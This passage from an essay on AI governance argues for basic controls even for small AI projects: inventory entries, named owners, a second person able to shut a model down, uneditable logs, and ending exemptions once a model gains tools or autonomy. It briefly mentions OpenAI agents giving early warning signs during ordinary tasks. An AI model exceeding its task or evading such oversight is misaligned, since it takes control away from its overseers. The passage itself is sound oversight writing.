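A few basic controls are worth keeping at any size. San Francisco's network had no autonomy, but the city still needed a second engineer with working access. The State Department could not protect a server missing from its security staff's inventory. The summarising model therefore needs an inventory entry, a named owner, a second person who can shut it down, and a log that the owner cannot edit. Someone should also test that the network connection is off, since Anthropic and its contractor got this wrong.

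How much review a change needs depends on how many people it can affect. A second approval for every edit is probably unnecessary for five colleagues who can all read the prompt and its history. Grok's prompt needed one because a single edit reached everyone who used the bot. Yahoo's scanner was simple enough for a few engineers to write, but it needed a full security review because it handled all incoming mail.

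A project's subject is a poor guide to how much control it needs. Some of the earliest warning signs at OpenAI came from agents working on a spreadsheet and looking for a missing protein file, well before the hacking tests caused trouble. OpenAI now plans a common baseline of protection across its research systems, with stricter limits for higher-risk work. That seems better than exempting whole subjects that sound harmless.

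The risk from exempt projects also adds up. If 1,000 small projects each do 100 runs at the illustrative rate of 1 incident in 50,000 runs, the expected number of incidents is only 0.002 per project but two across the company. That rate would be a large overestimate for a model that only summarises text, but not necessarily for small projects whose models use tools. The company can make this calculation only if the exempt projects are in its inventory. It should also end an exemption automatically when a project connects its model to a tool, leaves it running overnight or launches copies of it, because any of these can turn a small system into a large or autonomous one without adding users.
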